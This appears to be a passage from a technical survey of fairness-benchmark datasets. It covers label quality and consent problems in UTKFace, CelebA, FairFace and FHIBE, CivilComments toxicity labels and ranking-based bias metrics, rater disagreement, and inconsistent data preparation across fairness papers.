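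Suppose that 60 of 100 people in each of two groups are really 30 or over. The labels are right for everyone in group A, but in group B they put 10 of the 60 below 30. A network trained on such labels learns to reproduce them exactly. Its results depend on what they are compared with:

| | Compared with the labels | Compared with real ages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| True positive rate, group A | 60/60 = 100% | 60/60 = 100% |
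| True positive rate, group B | 50/50 = 100% | 50/60 = 83% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 17 points |

More photographs or a different random split would not help, as long as the labels come from the same process.

If a second network gets every real age right, the benchmark still counts the 10 people in group B whose labels are wrong as false positives. The second network scores 95% for accuracy, with a false positive rate of 0% in group A and 10/50 = 20% in group B. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy and equalized odds would pick the one that underestimates ages in group B.

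Demographic parity does distinguish the two networks, since the first has a gap of 10 points and the second has none. But the gap could equally mean that the people photographed in group B really were younger, and the labels don't show whether they were.

Rearrest labels in COMPAS have a similar weakness, but arrests depend on many things that are missing from the file, so a model can only partly reproduce the pattern of policing. DEX estimated the ages in UTKFace from the same pixels that a network is trained on, so a network can learn DEX's systematic errors, and a more powerful network may well learn them better.

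Even a modest bias in the age labels would matter. Between 26 and 45, each year of age accounts for an average of about 2.2% of the faces in UTKFace. If the labels understated one group's ages by three years and that group had a typical age distribution, about 6.6% of its members would fall on the wrong side of a cut-off in that range. For comparison, Han and colleagues report a demographic parity gap of 25.7 percentage points between men and women for their plain baseline.

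A researcher can measure the bias only with faces whose real ages are known. Morph would allow a partial check, because its ages come from official records. *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that 80.4% of Morph's faces are Black and 19.2% are white, so running DEX on Morph could show whether DEX's errors differ between those two groups, though not for other groups.

### CelebA: labels with no fact to match

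CelebA, released in 2015, contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with each photograph labeled for 40 true-or-false attributes. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that the dataset's creators wrote only that "a professional labeling company" had annotated the images. Nobody has published how many people judged each face, who they were or what instructions they had.

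Fairness researchers most often predict "attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute. They take gender from the "male" attribute, so anyone marked false counts as female. Han and colleagues also predict "wavy hair" and "smiling" and use "young" as a second sensitive attribute. Shkabrii and colleagues add "high cheekbones" as a label.

Wu and colleagues tested how consistent such judgments are in two ways. They had two annotators label the same 1,000 CelebA faces independently. They also found 5,068 pairs of images in which the same picture of a face appears twice, perhaps with different brightness, and compared the labels that CelebA gives to the two copies. These are the results for the attributes that fairness papers use:

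| Attribute | Faces on which the annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with conflicting labels (of 5,068) |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 (6.8%) |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 (9.5%) |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 (8.7%) |
| Young | 169 | 190 (3.7%) |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 (3.9%) |
| Male | 23 | 12 (0.2%) |

If each annotator called about half the faces attractive, random labelling would have produced about 500 disagreements, so 377 is a poor result. CelebA's own labels are much more repeatable. The "attractive" labels conflict in 9.5% of duplicate pairs, which randomly flipping 5% of the labels would explain. The contrast is sharper for high cheekbones, where the annotators did no better than chance but more than 93% of the duplicate pairs have matching labels.

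One plausible explanation is that the company applied its own rules, or that the same person judged many of the faces. The company may also have labeled some duplicates together. A network can learn a rule like that even if other people would not recognize it. The plain baseline of Han and colleagues matches the "attractive" label for 78.2% of faces, while the two annotators agreed on only 62.3%. High accuracy on this task therefore shows that a network can predict the company's judgments, which other people may not share.

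Wu and colleagues also estimated error rates, but only for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, two people labeled at least 500 images that CelebA marked as having it and at least 500 marked as lacking it, then settled their disagreements. They judged "male" to be wrong for 4.2% of the faces with that label and missing from 0.2% of the faces without it, so the label is a fairly reliable record of apparent gender. They judged "bald" to be wrong for 43% of the faces with that label. Some of the differences between their labels and CelebA's may arise because the annotators saw only the cropped face, while the company may have seen the whole photograph.

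Apart from "male", none of the attributes in the table reached 95% agreement. The audit therefore provides no estimate of how many labels are wrong for most of the attributes that fairness papers predict on CelebA. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier check in which Terhörst and colleagues had three people look at 50 positive and 50 negative images for every attribute. Most of the wrong labels were among the positives. For a judgment such as "attractive", however, this kind of check measures only whether the evaluators share the company's opinion.

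Researchers can correct labels for visible attributes. Wu and colleagues relabeled "mouth slightly open", partly by hand and partly with classifiers, and networks trained on the new labels were more accurate. They also had to add a third value for faces where something hides the mouth. Nobody can correct the "attractive" labels, because attractiveness has no correct answer.

This makes the error-based criteria hard to interpret. On UTKFace, the equal opportunity gap is at least meant to measure errors about real ages. On CelebA, it measures whether the model agrees with the company equally often for the women and the men the company found attractive. If a dating app ranked its members with such a model, its users' tastes would matter much more than the company's. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, but, as in Adult, no decision depends on the prediction.

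Researchers can still use CelebA to show that a method works on a large set of images whose labels are strongly related to gender. "Smiling" is a better label than "attractive" for most purposes, because it describes something in the picture and people agree about it more often.

Labels from CelebA also spread to other datasets. Terhörst and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA and an older face dataset, then used them to produce 123.9 million labels for 3.3 million other photographs. They kept only high-confidence predictions. This removes many random errors, but if the company that labeled CelebA consistently applied an unusual rule, the classifiers can reproduce it with high confidence.

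CelebA also contains less independent evidence than its number of photographs suggests. It has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, so a test set of 20,000 images may show only about 1,000 people. A standard error that treats every image as independent will be too small, and a random split by image puts photographs of the same person in both the training and the test data. CelebA's recommended split keeps all photographs of a person in the same set.

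### Consent and scraping

AICIP collected the UTKFace images from the internet and does not mention asking the people in them for consent. Many of these people are children, who could not have given valid consent themselves. On the project page, AICIP states that copyright belongs to the original owners and offers to remove an image if its owner objects. The owner of a photograph is often the photographer, so the offer does not clearly extend to the person shown.

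Removing images from the original dataset would not remove them from copies. A Hugging Face user uploaded the images again as the *UTKFace Aligned & Cropped Faces Dataset* because the original link had stopped working. That copy carries an MIT license, which allows commercial use, although AICIP permits only non-commercial research and the uploader disclaims ownership, so someone who finds the dataset there could easily get the terms wrong. Fabris and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Peng and others that found similar problems with unclear licenses and derived datasets in three other popular collections of faces and people.

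Like UTKFace, CelebA is restricted to non-commercial research, so a company can't simply use either dataset to test a product, even if it is content with the labels. Celebrities expect to appear in public photographs, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have a stranger rate their looks for a machine learning dataset.

A photographer's license also does not mean that the people pictured consented. Flickr users can allow others to reuse their pictures, which may show friends, relatives or passers-by who had no say. FairFace has this problem too, though it improves on UTKFace in several ways.

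### FairFace: better balance, same kind of label

Karkkainen and Joo published FairFace in 2021 because existing face datasets consisted mostly of white people. According to its Hugging Face description, it has 108,501 images, chosen to balance seven race groups: White, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian. FairFace separates several groups that UTKFace merges under "Asian" or "Others", and has enough faces in each to estimate an error rate reasonably precisely.

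The labels are still judgments of appearance. Three crowd workers chose a race, gender and age group for each face, and the majority decided. If all three differed, three more workers labeled the image, and the researchers discarded it if those three did not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked the faces where its predictions differed from the labels.

Majority voting reduces careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when most annotators misjudge a face in the same way. Discarding disputed faces also makes the test easier, since the people whose race is hardest to judge by eye are more likely to be missing. Results on FairFace may therefore be too optimistic for these people.

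According to the summary reproduced by HyperAI, a model trained on FairFace was substantially more accurate on new datasets than models trained on earlier datasets, and its accuracy was consistent across race and gender groups. This is good evidence that a more varied training set helps, but weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because a model that repeats an error shared by the human judges would still be scored as correct.

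Balancing a dataset by race also does not balance ages between women and men. Shkabrii and colleagues predict whether a person in FairFace is at least 30, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Their plain baseline has a demographic parity gap of 23.0 points. FairFace records age groups instead of exact ages, so the cut-off has to be a boundary between groups, such as 30.

### FHIBE: consent and self-description

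Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in 2025, has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to the use of their images, were paid and can withdraw. They also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face.

Researchers at Sony AI tested existing models on tasks such as detecting faces, verifying identities and answering questions about pictures. Some models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced this to greater variety in hairstyles. They could do this because FHIBE records details such as hairstyle along with the demographic attributes. UTKFace doesn't record such details, so a researcher who found a gap there would have to label the hairstyles before checking whether they explained it.

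A researcher can also train an age classifier on UTKFace and test it on FHIBE, where mistakes that the classifier shares with the UTKFace labels should count as errors. In the example with groups A and B, this test would reveal the hidden gap of 17 points. The photographs in the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as lighting and pose, so a gap on FHIBE would not by itself prove that the training labels were at fault.

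FHIBE's size limits how small a difference in error rates researchers can detect with it. It has about five photographs per person, but precision depends mostly on the number of people. When two groups of 990 people have error rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points. For a group of 100 people compared with everyone else, it is about 5 points. Researchers cannot use FHIBE to measure how often an age check lets children through, because only adults took part.

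FHIBE is meant for evaluation and is far too small to train a large network from scratch. Anyone testing an in-processing method therefore needs another dataset for training, and the usual choices, UTKFace, CelebA and FairFace, all consist of photographs collected without asking the people in them for consent.

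## CivilComments: identities mentioned in online comments

In CivilComments, the sensitive attribute S describes a text, whereas in most of the datasets so far it describes a person, however inaccurately. Each row is a comment posted under a news article, the label Y is whether raters found it toxic, and S is whether it mentions an identity, such as Muslim or female. A fairness result on CivilComments is therefore about how a classifier treats certain topics, and only indirectly about how it treats people.

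### From a comment plugin to a toxicity label

Civil Comments was a plugin that independent news sites used to run their comment sections. According to TensorFlow's documentation for the dataset, the comments appeared on about 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017. When the platform shut down in 2017, its owners released the public comments as an open archive, with article numbers and timestamps but no user IDs. Jigsaw, which works on online abuse and is a unit of Google's parent company, then had crowd workers label almost 2 million comments for a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. The text and labels have a CC0 license, so anyone may use them for any purpose.

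*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. The toxicity value in the file is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. The competition set Y = 1 if this fraction was at least 0.5, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* page. Borkan and colleagues count 8% of 1.8 million comments as toxic.

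Sources disagree about the number of raters per comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports 3 to 10 for each comment and up to thousands for some, with almost 9,000 raters in total. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which studies 1.25 million of the comments, finds that 66% have four raters. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes a version of CivilComments, states that at least 10 people reviewed each comment in the original dataset, but this is wrong for most of the comments. The file has a column with the number of raters for each comment, so researchers can check the comments they use.

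When four raters label a comment, the fraction who call it toxic can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a tie counts as toxic. If 30% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, there is a 35% chance that at least two of the four will. With ten raters and the same cut-off, the chance is 15%. Changing the cut-off from "at least 0.5" to "more than 0.5" lowers the four-rater figure to 8%, so papers should state which rule they used.

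In a separate task, raters picked the identities that a comment refers to from a list covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability. People can recognize references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Only about 448,000 comments have these labels. They are not a random sample of the platform's comments, because Jigsaw used models to preselect some of them so that raters would see identities often. The identity columns are empty for all other comments. Filling these blanks with zeros labels well over a million comments as mentioning no identity, although no rater checked them for identities.

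This release is easy to confuse with an older one, since "Jigsaw toxicity data" could mean either. For its first Kaggle competition, Jigsaw used comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. A press article in the AI Incident Database describes 160,000 labels from 5,000 crowd workers on Wikipedia comments, with ten raters per comment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) notes that the "original" version of the open-source classifier Detoxify was trained on the Wikipedia comments and the "unbiased" version on Civil Comments.

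### Groups of comments, not groups of people

Three of the sample comments that Koh and colleagues print show what S records:

| Comment | Label | Identity recorded | Whose identity it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses." | Not toxic | Christian | The writer's |
| "I applaud your father. He was a good man!" | Not toxic | Male | A third person's |
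| An insult telling someone to learn to write a coherent sentence | Toxic | None | Nobody's |

The writer and the reader of the second comment could be of any gender. The third comment is the only one that attacks anyone, but it belongs to no group because it doesn't mention an identity. If it was one of many insults its target received for being a Muslim woman, the dataset would not show it.

A demographic parity gap on CivilComments is a difference in the share of comments flagged, for example between those that mention Black people and those that mention Christians. In the WILDS test set, 31.5% of the comments mentioning Black people are toxic, compared with 9.4% of those mentioning Christians, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of 22 points. To close that gap, a site could leave up about 1,080 of the 1,537 toxic comments that mention Black people, or remove about 2,950 (a quarter)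 of the harmless comments that mention Christians.

Demographic parity would require a filter to flag comments about each group at the same rate. People attack some groups online more than others, so this filter would let through the most abuse about the groups that get the most of it. But demographic parity doesn't depend on the toxicity labels, which is an advantage if raters tend to call any comment about gay people toxic. A gap in flagging rates alone is not enough to tell whether the raters or the commenters were prejudiced.

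Error rates better match the usual complaint about toxicity classifiers. A model can learn that words like "gay" and "Muslim" often occur in attacks and then flag harmless comments that contain them, including comments by gay or Muslim people about their own lives. The equal opportunity gap doesn't include these false positives because it compares true positive rates, and the label 1 marks the bad outcome here, as in COMPAS.

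### Three measures based on ranking

All of these gaps depend on a threshold, and different sites choose different ones. Some sites use the score only to decide which comments a moderator reads first. Borkan and colleagues therefore measure how well the scores rank toxic comments above non-toxic ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. It is 1 when every toxic comment scores higher than every non-toxic one, and 0.5 when the scores are random.

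For each identity, the comments that mention it form the subgroup and the rest form the background. The three measures compare different pairs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the subgroup. It is low if the classifier is bad at telling them apart.
- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic background comments with non-toxic subgroup comments. It is low if harmless mentions of the identity score too high, which leads to false positives.
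- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares non-toxic background comments with toxic subgroup comments. It is low if toxic comments that mention the identity score too low, which leads to false negatives.

For example, two classifiers could give the same scores to six background comments, while the second scores every comment that mentions the identity 0.35 lower than the first does.

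| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background, both classifiers | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Subgroup, classifier 1 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Subgroup, classifier 2 | 0.00, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 |

Each measure compares three toxic comments with three non-toxic ones, which makes nine pairs. Within the subgroup, classifier 1 gets one pair wrong, because it scores a toxic comment at 0.65 and a non-toxic one at 0.75. Its subgroup AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Classifier 2 lowers all these scores by the same amount, which doesn't change their order, so its subgroup AUC is also 0.89.

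BPSN compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments from the subgroup. Classifier 1 scores two harmless comments above the toxic comment at 0.50 and one above the toxic comment at 0.70. It therefore ranks three of the nine pairs incorrectly, and its AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Classifier 2 ranks all nine correctly.

Classifier 1, by contrast, does better on BNSP. It ranks every pair correctly, while classifier 2 gives one toxic subgroup comment 0.30, below the harmless background comment at 0.40, for an AUC of 8/9. A threshold of 0.45 perfectly separates toxic from harmless background comments, but at that threshold classifier 1 flags two of the three harmless comments that mention the identity, and classifier 2 misses one of the three toxic ones.

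Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, using 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. For "homosexual", the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43, so harmless sentences with the word usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. Jigsaw then added harmless examples containing identity terms to the training data, and the AUC rose to 0.91. The template results overstated the improvement, which on real comments was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, the lengths the added data had targeted.

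A classifier can have a perfect AUC and still score groups differently. For "black", the later version's BPSN AUC was 1.0 to two digits, but harmless sentences with the word still tended to score higher than other harmless sentences, so a site with a low threshold could flag more of them. Borkan and colleagues' "average equality gap" detects such shifts by comparing a subgroup's harmless comments with other harmless comments, and its toxic comments with other toxic ones. Koh and colleagues also object that subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes a separate threshold for each subgroup. In the example, subgroup AUC was 0.89 for two classifiers that would need quite different thresholds.

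The Kaggle competition reduced each measure to one number with a power mean. *HateXplain* (2020), which uses the same measures on another dataset, gives the formula for N identities with AUCs m₁ to m_N:

M = ((m₁ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p)

A negative p gives more weight to the lowest values. With p = −5, AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.67, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.75. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) lists nine identities in the competition's score. The combined number makes entries easy to rank, but it doesn't show which identity a model scored poorly on.

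### The WILDS version and its worst group

Most recent papers on training methods use the WILDS version, which contains only the 448,000 comments with identity labels. Koh and colleagues split them into 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing, keeping all comments on the same article together. Because there are no user IDs, comments by the same writer may appear in more than one set.

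The WILDS version of CivilComments uses eight identities, some of which merge smaller categories. LGBTQ, for example, combines five of the identity columns in Jigsaw's data. Each identity has a toxic and a non-toxic group, for 16 groups in total. The groups can overlap. For example, a comment that asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing belongs to two groups. Comments that mention none of the eight identities are not in any group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups. Accuracy on a toxic group is the true positive rate for that identity, and accuracy on a non-toxic group is 1 minus the false positive rate.

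The plain baseline in 2020, a small pretrained language model called DistilBERT, classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in the worst group. Its main weakness was missing toxic comments in general, because they are a minority of the data. When Koh and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. The best method they tried reached 70.0% in the worst group. Balancing the two classes, which does not use identities, therefore achieved about 13 of the best method's 14 points of improvement.

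Another in-processing method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), trains the model to minimize the highest loss of any group. Koh and colleagues report detailed results for a version that used only the toxic and non-toxic classes as groups. The rates below follow from their accuracies and group sizes:

| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Share toxic | False positive rate | True positive rate |
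|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,872 | 31.5% | 27.8% | 79.6% |
| White | 7,969 | 28.2% | 26.6% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 27.5% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23.3% | 19.3% | 72.1% |
| Male | 14,295 | 15.4% | 11.6% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 14.9% | 12.6% | 72.0% |
| Female | 16,449 | 13.8% | 10.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 13,361 | 9.4% | 7.4% | 69.2% |

The identities rank in almost the same order by false positive rate as by share of toxic comments. A classifier that treats the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity would be expected to produce this pattern, although harmless comments about race may also be harder to recognize.

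The table also shows that worst-group accuracy does not measure whether error rates are equal across groups. The lowest accuracy is 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians, but harmless comments that mention Black people are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those that mention Christians. A method could raise worst-group accuracy by detecting more of the toxic comments that mention Christians without changing that disparity. A classifier that was right 60% of the time in all 16 groups would have an equalized odds gap of zero but a worst-group accuracy of only 60%. A paper about disparities should therefore report all 16 accuracies.

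The most recent scores are barely higher than those from 2020. *UNMASK* (August 2026) reports worst-group scores of 59.0% and 55.7% for plain baselines built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The best method retrains only the model's last layer on data balanced across groups, and reaches 71.8% with BERT and 72.1% with RoBERTa. The BERT result varies by about 2 points between runs, so it is hard to distinguish from the 70.0% that Koh and colleagues obtained with a smaller model.

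Noisy labels may be part of the reason. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments that mention some identity, 100 would strike 80% of people as toxic and the other 900 would strike 10% as toxic. With four raters per comment and a cut-off of 0.5, about 97 of the 100 would be labeled toxic, but so would about 47 of the 900. A classifier that always agreed with the majority of the public would catch only 97 of the 144 comments labeled toxic, or 67%. With ten raters per comment, it would catch over 98%. Anyone can test this explanation by repeating an evaluation on only the comments with ten or more raters and checking whether results for the worst group improve.

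The group with the lowest accuracy also depends on the model. For Koh and colleagues' plain baseline, it was toxic comments that mention other religions. The model was only 57.4% accurate on these, so it missed about 43% of them. A simple fixed model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so it wrongly flagged more than half of them. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore mean that a site leaves up abuse or that it removes harmless comments.

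*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses the same 16 groups, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also tests on WILDS. The second paper treats mentions of identities as a misleading clue that a model should learn to ignore, but they are not always misleading. For example, the word "Muslim" can turn an insult into an attack on a religion, which a classifier that could not detect the word would miss.

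### How raters' identities and beliefs change the label

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues tested whether Jigsaw would have obtained different labels from different people. They took 25,500 Civil Comments, a third sampled for mentions of African Americans, a third for mentions of LGBTQ people and a third for neither. They recruited three pools of American raters, made up of African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each comment, producing 382,500 ratings.

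On average, the pools differed little. The control raters' odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ raters, a small but statistically significant difference. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. The gaps were wider for more specific questions. For identity attacks, the control raters' odds were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.942 times those of the African American pool.

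The pools disagreed more on individual comments than the averages suggest, in both directions. For about 12% of comments, the mean ratings of the control pool and a specialized pool differed by at least one point on the four-point scale. With five raters per pool, some of this disagreement must be chance, and a second control pool would have shown how much. But 71% of the comments with these large differences mention identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly, so the disagreement is concentrated in the comments that a fairness test uses.

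Some comments would get different labels depending on who rated them. Four out of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Every LGBTQ rater, but no control rater, gave the toxic label to a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behavior. Goyal and colleagues picked these from the comments on which the two groups differed most, so they are extreme cases. Still, if the control pool supplied the labels, a classifier that matched the LGBTQ raters on both comments would be marked as making one false negative and one false positive.

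Goyal and colleagues also trained a model on each pool's ratings. When tested on the original Civil Comments labels, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings had the lowest AUC, at 0.869, compared with 0.903 for the control pool and 0.914 for the African American pool. On HateCheck, a separate test set for hate speech, it had the highest, at 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool and 0.709 for the African American pool. Which raters appear to produce the best model therefore depends on the test labels.

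Raters' beliefs seem to affect their judgments more than their demographics do. In Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 Americans each rated the same 15 social media posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The difference between Black and white raters was much smaller, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The posts were not news comments, but the result suggests that recruiting raters by race alone would leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

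A vote among random raters can hide a minority's view even when the minority is unanimous. Goyal and colleagues put the African American share of the US population at 13.4%. If a random pool matched that share, a comment that every African American rater found toxic and nobody else did would get at least two toxic votes out of four only 9% of the time. The other 91% would be labeled harmless, and a classifier that flagged them would appear to make false positives. As with rearrest in COMPAS, a fairness method could then close a measured gap by making the classifier worse for the people the method was supposed to protect.

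Keeping the fractions preserves some information that 0/1 labels lose, such as the difference between a comment with a value of 0.5 and one with 1.0. The fractions don't show who disagreed, though. A value of 0.25 could mean that one rater was careless or that the only rater who understood the insult objected to it. Jigsaw released the individual votes in 2019, so researchers can model each rater separately. In the text for a later competition, Jigsaw acknowledged that majority voting discards meaningful information.

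Other datasets are better suited to studying which raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the subject, lists several that record the raters' backgrounds. One, by Kumar and colleagues, has toxicity ratings of posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, along with each rater's gender, race, religion, politics and other characteristics. Their paper, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, reports that tuning a classifier such as Perspective API to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Personal filters could use such a model, but a news site that shows everyone the same comments would still have to decide whose judgment to follow.

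### Dialect, old news comments and language models

CivilComments has no column for dialect, although one of the best-known complaints about toxicity classifiers concerns dialect. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work that found Perspective API more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English. Because such comments often mention no identity, a classifier could flag harmless ones twice as often as other harmless comments and still show no gap for any identity labeled in CivilComments.

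Adding raters of another race might not solve this problem. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between white and Black raters in how offensive they found posts in African American English, though they had expected white raters to find them more offensive. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters did rate such posts as more offensive. A test for dialect needs comments labeled by dialect and raters who understand that dialect.

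Koh and colleagues note that most of the comments date from a single year, so the dataset is a poor test of how a classifier handles new slang or new targets. It also doesn't test performance in other languages, or on platforms where people write differently than they do under news articles. Raters didn't see the comment being answered, so they had to guess whether the question about bicycle licensing was a sneer or a reply to one. TensorFlow also offers 9,969 comments that raters judged with the preceding comment in view, which allows a small check on the effect of missing context.

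Researchers now also use the dataset to test language models as moderators. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, from October 2026, sends a model each comment with ten yes/no questions and compares the answers with the raters' votes. It labels some of the older classifiers in the comparison "contaminated", including Detoxify's "unbiased" version, because they had been trained on the same Civil Comments labels. A high score for such a classifier partly reflects memorized labels. Language models may also have seen the data, as with Adult.

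*"You" Is Not Toxic*, also from October 2026, gives Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 the same four-level question and definitions that the raters had. This is a fairer comparison than letting a model use its own definitions, but each answer is a single judgment, while the label summarizes several votes. The paper therefore also estimates how a majority of infinitely many raters would have voted. This removes the random variation from having four particular raters, but not the bias of the pool they came from.

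A model whose predictions differ from the labels more often on comments about gay people may be biased, or its predictions may match the judgments of raters whom the majority outvoted. Researchers can check this with the comments that Goyal and colleagues had relabeled. If a model's false positives on comments about gay people mostly disappear when LGBTQ raters supply the labels, a fairness method that removes those "errors" would train the model against those raters' judgments.

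## Preparing the data and checking that there is a disparity to reduce

Two papers that report results on "COMPAS" may have used different rows, labels and groups, and these choices affect the size of the gap that a fairness method is supposed to reduce. A sensible order of work is to choose one version of the file, define the label, code the sensitive attribute, handle missing values, split the data, repeat the run with several random seeds, and measure the plain baseline before trying any fairness method.

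Papers often leave these choices out. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments on tabular data in 142 fairness papers. Of the 262 that involved a prediction task, 16% gave too little information to tell which label the model predicted, and 9% too little to identify the sensitive attribute. For half of the 262, readers would have to guess the input features or could not determine them at all. Source code was available for only 39% of the 280. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found similar practices, except that researchers had quickly adopted the newer census tasks.

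### The file and the label

A dataset's name rarely identifies a single file. Bank Marketing comes in four versions, and Simson and colleagues found two of them in use. Most papers on Adult use 48,842 rows, or 45,222 after dropping incomplete ones, but Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use 30,162 in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They attribute the difference to missing values, but 30,162 is the number of complete rows in the training file alone. For COMPAS, Barenstein's correction belongs in this step.

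Published descriptions of a dataset can be wrong, so it helps to check row counts and group sizes in the file itself. The Fair Fairness Benchmark paper by Han and colleagues, which aims to standardize this kind of work, contains several mistakes. It gives the sensitive attributes for Bank Marketing as gender and race instead of age. Its overview table also lists age for COMPAS, although the experiments use gender and race, and the ratio of 1 to 4.25 in that table is the ratio of women to men.

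The appendix entry for the Jigsaw comments mistakenly repeats the description of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. It also links to Jigsaw's older Wikipedia comments, which lack the identity labels that the experiments need. The baseline has an accuracy of 68.1% on the comments and an F1 score of 65.8%. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and errors make up 31.9% of the comments, so true positives must make up about 31%. At least that share of the test comments was therefore toxic, compared with 8% in the full data. Someone must have resampled or filtered the comments, but the appendix entry, where a reader would look for an explanation, doesn't give one.

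The training settings conflict too. In one description, the learning rate starts at 0.001 and halves every 50 steps, and training stops once it falls below 0.00001, which takes 350 steps. The table of settings lists a starting rate of 0.01, a tenfold cut every 50 steps, and 150 steps in total. A reader would have to check the public code to find out which is right.

The main choice for the label is which outcome to code as 1. FairGround, the library introduced in *Bias Begins with Data*, uses the outcome that its annotators marked as preferable, if they marked one, and can also code the labels by majority and minority. In Han and colleagues' version of KDD Census, the ratio of labels implies that 1 means a low income, whereas in their version of Adult 1 means a high income. Equal opportunity gaps therefore concern low earners in KDD Census and high earners in Adult.

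### Who gets compared with whom

Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that used COMPAS, of which 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they had treated race. These 59 used eight different codings. Thirty-eight dropped some groups, 20 merged some, and one kept all six categories. In 53 papers only two groups remained, most often black and white defendants. Only the paper that kept all six categories had separate Asian and Native American groups. Few papers of this kind justify their choice of coding.

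The coding can change the result a good deal. ProPublica's counts of COMPAS ratings give these false positive rates:

| Groups compared | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white defendants, others dropped | 45% and 23% | 21 points |
| Black defendants and everyone else | 45% and 22% | 23 points |
| White defendants and everyone else | 23% and 38% | 14 points |

The ratings are identical in all three rows. The gap is smaller in the last row because defendants who were neither black nor white had a false positive rate of only 19%, and this coding averages them with black defendants, which gives a rate that represents neither group well.

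On German Credit, 10 of 22 papers derived sex or gender from the combined column for sex and marital status. Cooper and colleagues removed the 310 people with the ambiguous code. This is a legitimate fix, but it leaves only 92 women among 690 borrowers.

Nine papers used Bank Marketing, with seven combinations of file version, sensitive attribute and grouping. The sensitive attribute was age, job or marital status. Age was coded in three ways. One compares people aged 25 to 59 with everyone younger or older, which puts students and pensioners in the same group.

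Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by F1 score and by equalized odds gap. The F1 rankings mostly agreed across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The equalized odds rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, and one model went from second best to second worst between two versions.

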